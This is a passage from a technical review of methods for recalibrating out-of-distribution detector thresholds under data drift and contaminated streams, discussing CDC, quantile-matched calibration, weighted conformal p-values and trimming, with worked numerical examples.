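A report on recalibration should give the FPR and TPR together for each cell, with the numbers of ID inputs and outliers used to compute them. It should also compare methods' TPRs at the same realised FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring the realised FPR on data like those the system will receive, and the TPR separately for each type of attack at a strict FPR such as 1%. Showing a short stretch of the ROC curve around the threshold also seems useful, because a small error in the FPR can change the TPR greatly, as in their example where it jumps from 11.4% to 100%.

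The results should include cells without drift, where a good method should not make performance worse, and cells with downward drift, where the old threshold misses outliers unnecessarily. Reporting these separately prevents a large number of cells with upward drift from hiding failures in the others.

Finally, a new method needs comparing with the plain stream quantile. That baseline's FPR is at most α/(1 − π), apart from sampling error, so it would meet the 1.1α limit at π = 1% and π = 5% whatever the outliers looked like. At π = 10%, with α = 10%, it would meet the limit if it caught at least 1% of the outliers. Meeting the limit in every test at these values of π is therefore no evidence that a more elaborate correction was necessary. Balachandran's list of detectors doesn't include this baseline.

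## Experiments on simulated streams with drift and outliers

Balachandran's July 2026 preprint contains the most direct comparison of a fixed threshold with one reset from contaminated, unlabelled data. Balachandran, the sole author, is an independent researcher. He plans to release the code and per-run results once a journal accepts the paper, so nobody else can recompute his averages yet. As of early October 2026, there appeared to be no later version or independent replication.

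### How he built the streams

Balachandran took existing datasets, ran every input through an encoder once and stored the resulting features. His 96 settings fall into four families:

- **Trained vision:** a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) or a vision transformer, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The outliers are digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, Tiny ImageNet photographs or images from the other CIFAR set.
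- **Frozen vision:** DINOv2 and CLIP, two general-purpose image encoders that he used as they were, without further training.
- **Text:** RoBERTa, a language model, with film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as ID inputs. The outliers are newsgroup posts, news articles and sentence pairs from a reasoning benchmark.
- **Documents:** LayoutLMv3, which encodes both the text and the layout of a page, with scanned pages from the Tobacco collection and financial documents.

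The detector whitens the features using only ID training data, and scores each input by its distance to its nearest neighbours in a store of ID features. Each stream mixes ID test inputs with outliers, which arrive either independently or in bursts. The nominal level is 10% throughout the main experiments.

The only drift is the difference between training and test inputs, which stays constant throughout each stream. The experiments therefore test how well a method corrects a mismatch that exists from the start, like a change of lens at the nature reserve, but not how quickly it adapts to one that keeps growing, like a slow change of season.

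### The fixed threshold and attempts to correct it

With a threshold set on training data, the mean FPR was 19.4%, or 1.94 times the nominal 10%. An oracle calibrated on held-out ID test data had a mean FPR of 10.0%. Across the encoder families, the FPR ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the nominal level, and in the worst single cells it reached about four times that level. Balachandran doesn't say which family had which figure.

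He then tried to repair the old reference set instead of replacing it. One attempt moved its centre to match the current ID data. Another matched both the mean and the variance, using either the true values from known ID data or values estimated from the stream. He reports how much of the gap between 19.4% and 10.0% each repair closed, which implies these rates:

| Reference set | Share of the gap closed | Implied mean FPR |
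|---|---|---|
| Original training data | – | 19.4% |
| Mean corrected | 0% | 19.4% |
| Mean and variance corrected, estimated online | about 38% | about 15.8% |
| Mean and variance corrected, true values | about 75% | about 12.4% |
| Held-out ID test data (oracle) | 100% | 10.0% |

Even the true mean and variance leave a quarter of the gap, so the shape of the distribution or the relations between features must also differ. The online version does much worse, and Balachandran doesn't explain why. If it estimated the variance only from inputs that looked ordinary, it would have left out part of the upper tail, where the excess false positives are. If it used the whole stream, outliers would have inflated the variance, and the threshold would more likely have been too high than too low.

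He concludes that a method should avoid estimating the drifted distribution, as CDC does. But such estimates can work on some data. *CyberCane* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, tested one on unlabelled email. The method fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the lower mean as legitimate mail and sets the threshold at its 99th percentile, for a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. It assumes that legitimate and phishing mail form two distinct groups of scores.

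On one collection, DataPhish, the reset lowered the FPRs of the conventional trained detectors, but only to between 5.0% and 10.0%. The paper's own detector stayed at or below 0.3% and caught 62.0% of the phishing mail. On older collections, the best conventional detector did better, with FPRs between 0.2% and 3.4%, depending on the collections involved, compared with 1.7% to 3.9% for the paper's detector. After the same reset, one detector can meet the limit while another exceeds it tenfold, and staff without labels would have trouble telling which had happened.

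### How much of the gap is drift?

Balachandran attributes the doubled FPR to drift, but part of it may come from reusing training data. He found that correcting the mean achieved nothing, while correcting the variance helped. Reuse would produce this pattern, because fresh inputs have almost the same mean as the inputs used to fit the whitening but spread a little more widely. Real drift can also widen a distribution without moving its centre, so the pattern isn't proof, though a new lens or microphone would often move the mean too.

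Training data could have influenced the scores through the encoder, the whitening and the store of neighbours. Balachandran doesn't say whether he kept the reference inputs out of any of these. Including those inputs would probably affect the four families differently.

For trained vision models, there is outside evidence from *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, which followed a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10, the architecture and dataset in some of Balachandran's settings. The training features collapsed but the test features didn't, which would raise test scores even without drift. The size of the effect depends on the network. With VGG, the spread of the training features on CIFAR-10 didn't shrink to a negligible level.

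Whitening adds to this. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a ResNet-18's 512 features, the formula for reused data gave an FPR of about 14%, assuming independent, normally distributed features and a squared-distance score. A vision transformer with 768 features, a common size, would have about 17%. Balachandran used a shrinkage estimator, which reduces the error by pulling the estimated covariance toward a simpler form, but it changes little with 50,000 images. These figures are only a rough guide because his score was a nearest-neighbour distance, but whitening alone could explain a good part of the excess in this family.

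**Frozen vision.** DINOv2 and CLIP weren't trained to classify the ID training images, so the class-mean collapse shouldn't occur. The whitening and the neighbour store could still have an effect. If the inflation were much lower in this family than in the trained family, that would point to the encoder's training as the main cause.

For text, some of the difference may be real. In the most common release of SST-2, the training examples include many short phrases cut from reviews, while the test examples are whole sentences. If Balachandran used that release, the training and test inputs differ in length and structure. Setting aside a random part of the training set would not remove this difference, though setting aside only whole sentences might. The difference still comes from how the dataset's makers prepared it, not from a change over time.

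**Documents.** Reuse is a more serious problem with small datasets because the estimated covariance fits each input more closely. The Tobacco collection that researchers most often use for classification has only 3,482 pages, while the standard LayoutLMv3 has 768 features. Shrinkage matters much more at that size. Balachandran doesn't report how many pages he used or how he divided them, so the effect could be anything from slight to dominant.

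Niekurzak and colleagues fitted their speech detector to only 2,580 genuine recordings, with 768 features per layer and the same kind of shrinkage as Balachandran. Without shrinkage, new recordings would have a squared distance about 43% larger on average than the recordings used for the fit. A threshold set on the recordings used for the fit would probably have flagged far too many new ones. The team instead set it on 2,548 other genuine recordings, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, and it flagged about 0.7% of genuine test recordings from the same source. The same threshold flagged 20.2% on the later dataset, so that rate came almost entirely from the change of data.

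Balachandran argues that training data is all a real system has, but its engineers can set some of it aside before they train anything. Doing so in his experiments would separate the effects of reusing training data from those of drift. For DINOv2 and CLIP, this would only require refitting the whitening and rebuilding the store, not retraining the encoder.

Whether reuse caused the entire gap also affects the case for CDC. If it did, a held-out reference set would restore the 10% rate and catch as many outliers as the oracle, but leave less data for training. CDC also lowers the FPR, but it misses a large share of those outliers.

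### What CDC achieved

CDC, which flags a reduced share of the stream to allow for outliers and sampling error, had a mean FPR of 4.2% in the 1,695 drift-affected cells with a contamination rate of at most 10%. In 95% of those cells, the FPR was 6.3% or less. The highest was 7.5%, which is below both α and the pass limit of 11%.

The price was missed outliers. The median TPR retention was 66.5%, which means that in a typical cell CDC caught about two thirds as many outliers as the oracle. It varied by encoder family:

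| Encoder family | Median TPR retention |
|---|---|
| Frozen vision | 77.6% |
| Documents | 68.4% |
| Trained vision | 63.0% |
| Text | 59.3% |

Retention also fell as outliers became more common, with medians of about 81%, 75% and 54% at contamination rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Balachandran compares the overall median with the ceiling from his two-world theorem, which is 69% at a contamination rate of 5%. But his benchmark outliers are easier to detect than those in the theorem, and the medians at 5% and 10% are above the ceiling at those rates. An overall median near the ceiling therefore doesn't show that CDC is close to the best possible method for these streams.

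Sending the outliers in bursts made almost no difference. Across the 840 cells with bursts, the mean false-positive rate was 4.1% and every cell again passed. This result does not cover bursts of in-distribution inputs.

Balachandran also tried CDC without the safety margin on its contamination estimate. The mean FPR rose only to 4.5%, retention rose to 70.7%, and every cell still passed. This version kept the margin on the quantile, which has about five times the effect in a window of 4,000 scores at α = 10%. He doesn't report a version with neither margin, so his results don't separate the detection lost to sampling margins from the detection lost to the contamination correction.

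Balachandran repeated the experiments once with five random seeds he hadn't used during development. CDC passed every drift-affected cell, with a mean FPR of 4.3% and a retention of 63.2%. On bursty streams the mean FPR was 4.4%. This makes it unlikely that the results came from a lucky choice of streams, but the 96 settings were the same as before, so the repetition provides little evidence about other datasets or other kinds of drift. He describes his pass criteria as pre-registered but cites no public registration.

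### A limit on the FPR, not the nominal rate

CDC's average FPR was 5.8 percentage points below the nominal 10%, while the fixed threshold's was 9.4 points above it. Balachandran's abstract says that CDC "restores nominal FPR", but it restores only the guarantee that the FPR is at most 10%.

In a system that receives 10,000 inputs a day, including 100 outliers, the average rates would produce 1,921 false alarms a day with the fixed threshold, 990 with the oracle and 416 with CDC. If the oracle caught 75 of the outliers, CDC would catch 50 at a retention of 66.5%. Some operators would welcome this trade, but an operator who chose a nominal level of 10% had accepted about 990 false alarms a day in order to catch the other 25 outliers too.

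The plain stream quantile, for which Balachandran reports no results, might have missed fewer of those outliers. To estimate the difference roughly, suppose current ID scores have mean 0 and outlier scores have mean 2, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so that the oracle catches 76% of outliers. Drift has increased the standard deviation of the ID scores by half without moving their median, which raises the fixed threshold's FPR to 19.6%. CDC uses a window of 4,000 scores, the size in one of Balachandran's examples, and fails with probability at most 5%.

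| Contamination π | Plain quantile: FPR | Plain quantile: retention | CDC: FPR | CDC: retention | CDC's measured median retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3% | 98% | 6.7% | 90% | 81% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 91% | 4.1% | 79% | 75% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 80% | 1.9% | 62% | 54% |

In this example, the plain quantile also keeps the FPR below 10% in every row, and it catches more outliers than CDC. CDC adds protection when outliers score lower than ID inputs or when a window sets the threshold too low by chance. An operator who can tolerate an FPR about one percentage point above α, apart from sampling error, has little reason to accept CDC's lower TPR.

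CDC's three calculated FPRs average 4.2%, the same as the measured mean. The agreement may be a coincidence, because other combinations of drift and window size would give the same average. Still, the example shows that CDC can have a low FPR without drift inflating the contamination estimate. At π = 1%, CDC flags 7.3% of the stream instead of 10%, and almost all of the reduction comes from the two sampling margins. Larger windows would then recover much of the lost TPR.

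### Results that are missing

Balachandran doesn't report how CDC performs when ID scores fall, the case in which its contamination estimate can be too low. The experiments therefore don't show how often its FPR would exceed α in practice.

He also does not report CDC's results for streams in which half the inputs are outliers. His grid includes this contamination rate, which, judging by the cell counts, accounts for 576 of the 2,304 CDC cells. Because CDC can flag only a few inputs, it probably missed nearly all the outliers in those cells and had a very low FPR.

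The main results also exclude 33 cells with little contamination where the fixed threshold's FPR was below 12%. These cells are the closest in the grid to a stream without drift. They are too few to establish much, but they could give a first indication of how many detections an operator would lose by running CDC when the old threshold is still roughly right.

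## Experiments with quantile matching and reweighted calibration data

CDC and the plain stream quantile take the threshold from the new inputs. Two other label-free methods keep the old calibration data but use it differently. Quantile Thresholded Confidence (QTC), which Yilmaz and Heckel built for prediction sets, calibrates on the old data at a level different from the target level. Weighted conformal p-values give an old input more weight if similar inputs have become more common.

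### Matching quantiles of confidence

Yilmaz and Heckel tested two ways of building a prediction set. Thresholded prediction sets (TPS) include every class whose softmax probability is at least 1 − τ. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add classes, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches about τ. For both methods, the engineer uses labelled old images to choose τ so that the sets contain the right label for a fraction 1 − α of those images.

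On images of a new kind, that τ usually gives the wrong coverage. But there is some other level β for which calibrating on the old images gives the τ that the new images need. QTC estimates β from the classifier's confidence, its largest softmax probability, which is available without labels. It makes two estimates:

- **QTC-T:** Find the confidence below which a share α of the new images fall. The estimate is the share of old images below that value.
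- **QTC-S:** Find the confidence that a share α of the old images exceed. The estimate is the share of new images above that value.

Suppose the old images are photographs, the new ones are sketches and α is 10%. If 10% of the sketches have a confidence below 0.40 but only 3% of the photographs do, QTC-T gives 3%. If 10% of the photographs have a confidence above 0.99 but only 4% of the sketches do, QTC-S gives 4%. QTC takes the smaller value, 3%, and sets τ so that the sets cover 97% of the labelled photographs. These larger sets are meant to cover about 90% of the sketches.

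Networks tend to be overconfident, so QTC-T can be inaccurate if the confidences aren't spread smoothly at the low end. QTC-S relies on the high end instead. In the experiments, neither estimate was consistently better, and the smaller of the two did about as well as the better one. Using the smaller β also gives larger sets, so when the estimates disagree, QTC errs towards too much coverage.

Coverage depends on the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, but QTC uses only the classifier's highest label probability. The method therefore relies on an unstated link between the two. If the classifier becomes confidently wrong on new images, its confidence hardly changes, so QTC makes almost no correction.

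### How much coverage it recovers

The earlier sketch example, in which coverage fell from 90% to 64%, used APS on the ImageNet-Sketch dataset. TPS was one of the two methods whose coverage fell to 38%. Living-17 tests a subtler change, in which the class names stay the same but the breeds differ. For example, the old "domestic cat" images show tiger cats and Egyptian cats, and the new ones show Persians and Siamese. APS had 68% coverage on Living-17.

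Yilmaz and Heckel report that QTC closed almost the whole coverage gap for TPS across the ImageNet and breed-change tests. It also narrowed the gap for both TPS and APS at other coverage targets on the ImageNet tests. They compared QTC with regression models that predict τ from summaries of the classifier's confidence, such as its average. They trained these models on 90 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 18 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The best of these models improved coverage only inconsistently, so training on artificial corruptions didn't transfer reliably to natural changes.

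Another test compared QTC with weighted calibration, the approach described below. The new images were infographics from DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles. When the labelled calibration data covered all six styles, weighting closed the gap, while QTC only narrowed it. When the calibration data contained only ordinary photographs, QTC did slightly better. A third method, based on rejection sampling, produced sets containing nearly every label once the target exceeded 90%.

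QTC-S failed on this test. Yilmaz and Heckel suggest that their network, trained to adapt to new styles, gave nearly every image a confidence close to 1. The weighting methods had the advantage of a separate classifier that used the network's internal features.

### A case where the method provably works

Yilmaz and Heckel prove that TPS with QTC-T reaches the right coverage in a simple model with two classes and two features. One feature always indicates the right class, while the other is misleading for some inputs. The old and new data differ only in how often this happens. The classifier relies on both features, so all its errors and low-confidence predictions occur where the second feature is misleading.

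Suppose the second feature misleads for 10% of old inputs and 30% of new ones. Misled inputs look the same in both datasets but are three times as common in the new one. If a threshold leaves out the right label for 6% of new inputs, it does so for 2% of old inputs. Likewise, if 6% of new inputs fall below a given confidence, so do 2% of old inputs. QTC-T therefore finds the correct β, 2%.

The proof requires α to be smaller than the classifier's error rate on old data, and the result is exact only with unlimited data. For the rates in this example, the error bound requires about 38 million images to estimate β to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Such bounds are usually very loose, but this one gives no practical assurance.

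### Why QTC needs a stream without outliers

Coverage requires every input to have a correct label, and outliers have none. QTC can't exclude outliers because it can't identify them. Suppose 5% of the photographs in the nature reserve's stream show cars, all with lower confidence than any animal, and the animals haven't changed. The confidence threshold with 10% of the stream below it then has only 5.3% of the animals below it. QTC-T gives a β of 5.3% and QTC-S gives 9.5%, but the correct β is 10%. With the smaller β, the prediction sets would cover 94.7% of the animals and be larger than necessary.

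When QTC-T sets the threshold for a detector whose score is 1 minus the confidence, it gives the same threshold as the plain stream quantile. It sets β to the share of old ID scores above the stream's (1 − α) quantile, and calibrating the old data at that β returns that quantile. QTC-T would therefore miss outliers for the same reason the stream quantile does.

### Reweighting the reference set

Weighted conformal p-values start from a ratio of densities,

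w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p is the density of the old ID inputs and q is the density of the current ones. If a kind of input has become five times as common, its weight is 5. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, give the p-value of a new input as

p-value = (w_new + sum of w_i over reference scores at least as large as the new one) / (w_new + sum of all w_i)

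When every weight equals 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The correction works because the weighted average of any quantity over old inputs equals its average over current inputs, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) explains. The weighted share of reference scores above a threshold therefore estimates the current FPR.

The guarantee assumes a weighted version of exchangeability in place of the ordinary one, which Jin and Candès also do in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023). If we pool the reference inputs with the new one and don't know which is which, ordinary exchangeability means that each is equally likely to be the new one, while the weighted version makes that probability proportional to the input's weight.

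Weighting requires every kind of current ID input to have had some chance of appearing in the reference set. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that no reweighting can correct for regions the old data don't cover. At the nature reserve, weights could handle a season with more foxes, but not a softer lens if the old camera never took photographs that blurry, because the reference set would contain no such photographs to weight more heavily.

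In practice, nobody knows the densities. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell current inputs from old ones. If η(x) is the probability it gives that x is current, the weight is

w(x) = (n_old / n_current) × η(x) / (1 − η(x))

where the n's are the numbers of inputs in each sample. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that this can give highly variable weights when the samples overlap little, and that estimating each density separately works poorly in many dimensions. It instead chooses weights directly, so that the reweighted old features match the current ones on average.

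### More photographs at night

Suppose 10% of the ID photographs in the reference set were taken at night, and the detector flags 40% of night photographs and 6.7% of day photographs. The overall FPR is 10%. If the animals become more active after dark and half of the ID photographs are now taken at night, the same threshold has an FPR of (40 + 6.7)/2, or 23.3%.

The weight classifier's data contain 1,000 reference photographs, 100 of them taken at night, and 1,000 current photographs, 500 of them taken at night. The classifier should give a night photograph a probability of 5/6 of being current, which corresponds to a weight of 500/100, or 5. A day photograph should get a weight of 500/900, or about 0.56.

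At the old threshold, the detector flags 40 night and 60 day photographs from the reference set. Their weights add up to about 233 out of 1,000, which reproduces the new FPR of 23.3% without any new labels. Raising the threshold until the flagged weight is 100 brings the FPR back to 10%. If day and night scores each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the new threshold flags 18.4% of night photographs and 1.6% of day photographs.

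The correction makes the reference set less informative because a small number of night photographs now carry half the weight. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 360, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 360 unweighted photographs.

### Outliers that resemble night photographs

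Now suppose cars also drive past in the dark, and the weight classifier can't tell them from night animals. The classifier learns how common each kind of picture is in the whole stream, but the right weights depend only on the ID part. The table assumes the same normal scores and a contamination of 10%. "Day-like" cars are ones the classifier can't tell from daytime animals.

| Current stream | Estimated weights, night and day | FPR after reweighting |
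|---|---|---|
| Half the animals at night, no cars | 5.0 and 0.56 | 10.0% |
| Half the animals at night, night-like cars | 5.5 and 0.50 | 9.2% |
| Half the animals at night, day-like cars | 4.5 and 0.61 | 10.9% |
| No change in the animals, night-like cars | 1.9 and 0.90 | 7.4% |

In the last row, the old threshold was right, and the correction makes detection worse. If the cars also score like night animals, the detector catches 33% of them after the correction instead of 40%. As in the two-world theorem, unlabelled images can't show whether the extra dark pictures are animals or cars.

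In *CONFHIT*, Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026) derived a bound that matches this pattern. They use weighted p-values to certify that a batch of computer-generated molecules contains at least one that works. In their theorem, the false-certification rate can rise if the weights are too large for calibration data scoring below the cut-off, or too small for data above it. Day-like cars cause both errors, which is why the FPR in the third row exceeds 10%, while night-like cars cause the opposite errors.

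Laghuvarapu and colleagues recommend three checks on estimated weights. The first compares a feature's average in the reweighted old data with its average in the new data. The second creates an artificial shift within labelled data and tests whether the method corrects it. The third varies the weights within a plausible range to see whether the conclusions change. The first check wouldn't detect night-like cars. In the second row, 55% of both the stream and the reweighted reference set looks like night photographs, so the averages match.

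In their experiments, estimated weights kept the error rate close to or below the target, while setting every weight to 1 sometimes let it rise above the target, especially when the target was strict. But their old data include both working and inactive molecules, so they can compare all of the old data with all of the new. The same comparison is misleading in OOD detection because the reference set contains no outliers.

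### Outliers unlike anything in the reference set

Cars that look like no reference photograph should distort the threshold much less. Such cars reduce the estimated weights of night and day animals by the same factor, which cancels out. Weighting could then outperform the plain stream quantile. In the earlier example with 20% cars, where the plain quantile caught only half of them, a correctly weighted threshold would catch them all with an FPR of 10%. This is consistent with the two-world theorem because weighting assumes that only the mix of animal photographs has changed.

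However, the p-value formula includes the new input's own weight. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 current photographs show such cars, and the weight classifier gives one of these photographs a 99.9% probability of being current. Its weight is then 999, more than the combined weight of all the reference photographs. Its p-value therefore can't fall below 51%, so the detector can't flag it, however high its score.

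Hennhöfer and Preisach cap extreme weights at the 95th percentile. Here the cars are 2.5% of the 2,000 pooled photographs, so the cap reduces their weight to that of a night photograph, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.5%. With more than 100 cars in the pool, the 95th percentile would be a car's weight, and the cap would no longer help. Setting the threshold at the weighted (1 − α) quantile of the reference scores avoids the problem because it leaves out the new input's weight, but the exact guarantee for small samples no longer applies.

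Another option is to make the weight estimates resistant to outliers. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) proves that one such estimator can still identify which variables the ratio depends on when outliers heavily contaminate both samples. The estimator uses a function designed to remove the outliers' influence, but this requires the outliers to stand out in some way, and night-like cars don't.

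### False discovery rate and false-positive rate

Experiments with weighted p-values mostly report the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Unlike the FPR, it depends on how many outliers there are and how many the detector catches.

If a detector catches 90% of outliers and 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, it raises 90 correct alarms, and an FDR of 10% allows 10 false ones. Among 9,900 ID inputs, that is an FPR of about 0.1%. If 5,000 of the inputs are outliers, the detector raises 4,500 correct alarms, and the same FDR allows 500 false ones among 5,000 ID inputs, which is an FPR of 10%.

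The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the FDR. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. It flags more readily when many p-values are small, since a larger set of alarms can include more false ones at the same FDR.

Its usual proof requires a form of positive dependence between the p-values, which weighting can destroy. Jin and Candès therefore designed a replacement, weighted conformalized selection, that controls the FDR exactly in finite samples if the weights are correct. *Almost Controlled* (2026) examines how badly the ordinary procedure can fail with weighted p-values. In one group of constructed cases, the largest excess over the target FDR was 51%, which required extreme weights.

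### The cost of weights in small samples

The smallest possible weighted p-value is w_new divided by the total weight, including w_new. The earlier reference set of twenty photographs, two of them taken at night, has a total weight of 20, and a new night photograph has a weight of 5. The new photograph's p-value is at least 5/25, or 20%, so at α = 10% the detector can't flag any night photograph. To flag one, it would need at least 45 reference photographs. Hennhöfer and Preisach call this problem resolution collapse.

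A randomised p-value removes the minimum p-value by multiplying the new input's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. The p-value of the strangest possible night photograph is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20%, so at α = 10% the detector flags it half the time, by chance. The variance of the p-value grows with the square of the new input's share of the total weight.

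Their remedy is kernel density estimation, which replaces each reference score with a small smooth curve centred on it and adds up the curves according to their weights. The p-value is the area under the combined curve to the right of the new score. It can be arbitrarily small without the use of random numbers, but the guarantee holds only approximately, with large samples and accurate weights.

They tested these options on nine anomaly-detection datasets, using 20 random splits of each. The test sets contained about 5% outliers, and the FDR target was 10%. They estimated the weights with a random forest. The table shows the average FDR followed by the average TPR for five of the datasets.

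| Dataset (reference inputs) | Weighted ranks | Weighted ranks, randomised | Weighted, smoothed | Unweighted, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC (106) | 0% / 0% | 7.5% / 10.0% | 7.8% / 41.7% | 9.5% / 50.0% |
| WDBC (178) | 0% / 0% | 10.8% / 9.0% | 9.5% / 35.0% | 8.6% / 39.0% |
| Musk (1,482) | 9.6% / 100% | 10.3% / 100% | 8.2% / 100% | 8.4% / 100% |
| Satellite (2,199) | 10.4% / 24.9% | 10.7% / 25.9% | 11.2% / 28.4% | 11.7% / 29.1% |
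| Mammography (5,461) | 1.7% / 3.8% | 1.7% / 4.3% | 3.7% / 7.7% | 4.5% / 8.5% |

The first two rows show zeros only because the detector flagged nothing. Even without weights, the smallest possible p-value on WBC is 1/107, or 0.9%. With 56 test inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could flag inputs with that p-value only if there were at least six of them, and the test set contained about three outliers.

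Smoothing recovered many of these detections, but the weighted smoothed version caught no more outliers than the unweighted one on any of the nine datasets. This is expected because random splits give old and new ID inputs the same distribution, so the correct weights were all equal. Any variation in the estimated weights came from noise or from the outliers in the test set. These experiments therefore measure how much weighting hurts when there is no drift.

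They also test much stricter thresholds than a nominal FPR of 10%. On Musk, the smoothed weighted version caught all of the roughly 38 outliers with an FDR of 8.2%. That is three or four false alarms among about 730 ID inputs, or an FPR near 0.5%. A detector that flags any input with a p-value of at most 10% can use much coarser p-values. With 106 reference inputs and a weight of 5, the smallest possible p-value is about 4.5%, which is below that threshold.

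Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of weighting under drift on sensor data from the space shuttle. They created a shift by selecting ID inputs according to their position along the direction in which the data vary most. They compared equal weights, weights estimated by logistic regression and the true weights, at an FDR target of 10%, and report that weighting restored control of the FDR. This selection keeps the inputs within the range of the old data, as the method requires. The demonstration doesn't vary how closely the outliers resemble the inputs that have become more common.

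## Experiments with filtered data and self-updating detectors

An engineer recalibrating on new data might first discard the inputs that look like outliers, then set the threshold on the rest. CDC instead keeps every score and corrects the quantile level. Some detectors go further than filtering and store their own decisions, so each decision affects later ones.

### Outliers in the reference set

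Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied reference sets that contain a few unnoticed outliers. They proved that the FPR is then at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (T − α)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of ID inputs and outliers in the reference set, and T is the average share of those outliers that score above the threshold. For a large reference set, this is the formula for the plain stream quantile in another form. High-scoring outliers push the threshold up, so the detector usually becomes too cautious.

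The experiments compared several repairs on six image collections, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the nearest-neighbour distance as the score. The nominal level was 1%. Each cell of the table gives the average FPR, followed by the TPR as a multiple of the TPR achieved with the contaminated set.

| Reference set | 1% outliers | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.8% / 1.00 | 0.5% / 1.00 | 0.4% / 1.00 |
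| Highest scores removed | 1.7% / 1.66 | 2.7% / 2.79 | 3.6% / 4.16 |
| Labelled outliers removed (50 labels) | 1.0% / 1.17 | 1.0% / 1.52 | 0.8% / 1.79 |
| ID inputs only | 1.0% / 1.17 | 1.0% / 1.55 | 0.9% / 1.96 |

In the second row, the method knew how many outliers there were and removed exactly that many of the highest scores. The FPR still rose to between 1.7 and 3.6 times the nominal level, because some of the removed inputs were ID and some outliers stayed behind. Removing the top share π of the scores and then taking the (1 − α) quantile of the rest flags a share π + α(1 − π) of the original set. As the section on CDC explained, that is right only if the detector catches every outlier. Otherwise

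FPR = α + π(1 − TPR)/(1 − π)

At 5% contamination, an FPR of 3.6% corresponds to a TPR of about 50%. The detector caught four times as many outliers as it did with the untouched set, but only by exceeding its false-positive limit.

### What 50 labels can do

The third row uses Label-Trim, in which a person inspects the 50 highest-scoring reference inputs and removes only the outliers. The high-scoring ID inputs stay, which preserves the upper tail of the ID distribution. At 1% and 3% contamination, the results almost match those of a pure ID set.

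Labeling 50 inputs chosen at random would work much worse, because the clean reference set would have at most 50 inputs. The smallest possible conformal p-value would then be about 2%, so the detector couldn't flag anything at α = 1%. Label-Trim keeps the large reference set and uses its labels where outliers are likely to be.

Bashari and colleagues proved that Label-Trim's FPR exceeds α by at most 1/(n₀ + 1), as long as the remaining outliers tend to score high and the number of labels is no more than α(n + 1), where n is the size of the reference set. On data from space-shuttle sensors, with α = 2% and 3% contamination, the proof covered up to 50 labels. With about 40 or more labels, the TPR was nearly as high as with pure ID data, and the FPR stayed under control even with more than 50.

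With too few labels, the detector stays conservative because some outliers remain in the reference set. A limit of 50 labels at α = 2% implies about 2,500 reference inputs. If 5% of them are outliers, 50 labels can remove at most 50 of the 125.

These experiments had no drift, but the method should also work on a window of recent inputs. The staff of the nature reserve could check the highest-scoring photographs from the past week, remove the cars and set the threshold on the rest. Checking the photographs would also let them distinguish cars from animals in fog, which they can't do from unlabelled scores. At α = 10%, they would probably need more than 50 labels, since a window of 2,500 photographs with 10% contamination contains 250 cars.

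### Trimming without labels

Suppose the staff have 1,000 recent photographs, all of animals, and the old threshold still flags 100 of them. They assume those 100 are cars, delete them and set a new threshold at the 90th percentile of the other 900. The new threshold is lower. It flags 90 of the 900 and would also flag the deleted 100, so the FPR on the original 1,000 photographs rises from 10% to 19%. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the threshold has dropped from 1.28 to 0.88. Repeating the procedure on the remaining photographs raises the FPR to 27%.

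Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, explains the general case of this error. After trimming with a fixed rule, the conformal guarantee holds for new inputs drawn from the distribution of the retained points. That distribution usually matches neither the clean data nor the original mixture. In the example, the 10% guarantee applies to animals that would have passed the old threshold, but the detector is also used on animals that would have failed it.

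Wang studied prediction sets, but the result translates directly to detectors. The FPR exceeds α by at most

(1 − c) × Δ + c × D

Here c is the share of outliers among the retained points. Δ is the largest amount by which trimming raises the CDF of the ID scores, and D is the largest amount by which the CDF of the retained outliers' scores exceeds that of all ID scores. The first term accounts for removing the wrong ID inputs, and the second for the outliers that remain. In the example, c is zero and Δ is 0.10, so the bound on the FPR is 20%, close to the actual 19%.

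Δ depends on how closely the filter follows the detector's score. At any score x, trimming raises the ID scores' CDF by the covariance, over ID inputs, between "the score is at most x" and "the filter keeps this input", divided by the share of ID inputs kept. If the filter's decisions are independent of the score among ID inputs, the covariance is zero and trimming leaves the ID score distribution unchanged. The dependence is strongest when the filter selects inputs by the detector's own score.

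The retained share of outliers is

c = π × k_out / ((1 − π) × k_ID + π × k_out)

where k_out and k_ID are the shares of outliers and ID inputs that the filter keeps. If a vehicle sensor beside the path let the staff discard 80% of the car photographs and only 5% of the animal ones, c would fall from 10% to 2.3%. The sensor would also have to discard clear and blurry animals equally often. If the filter keeps the same share of both groups, c stays at π.

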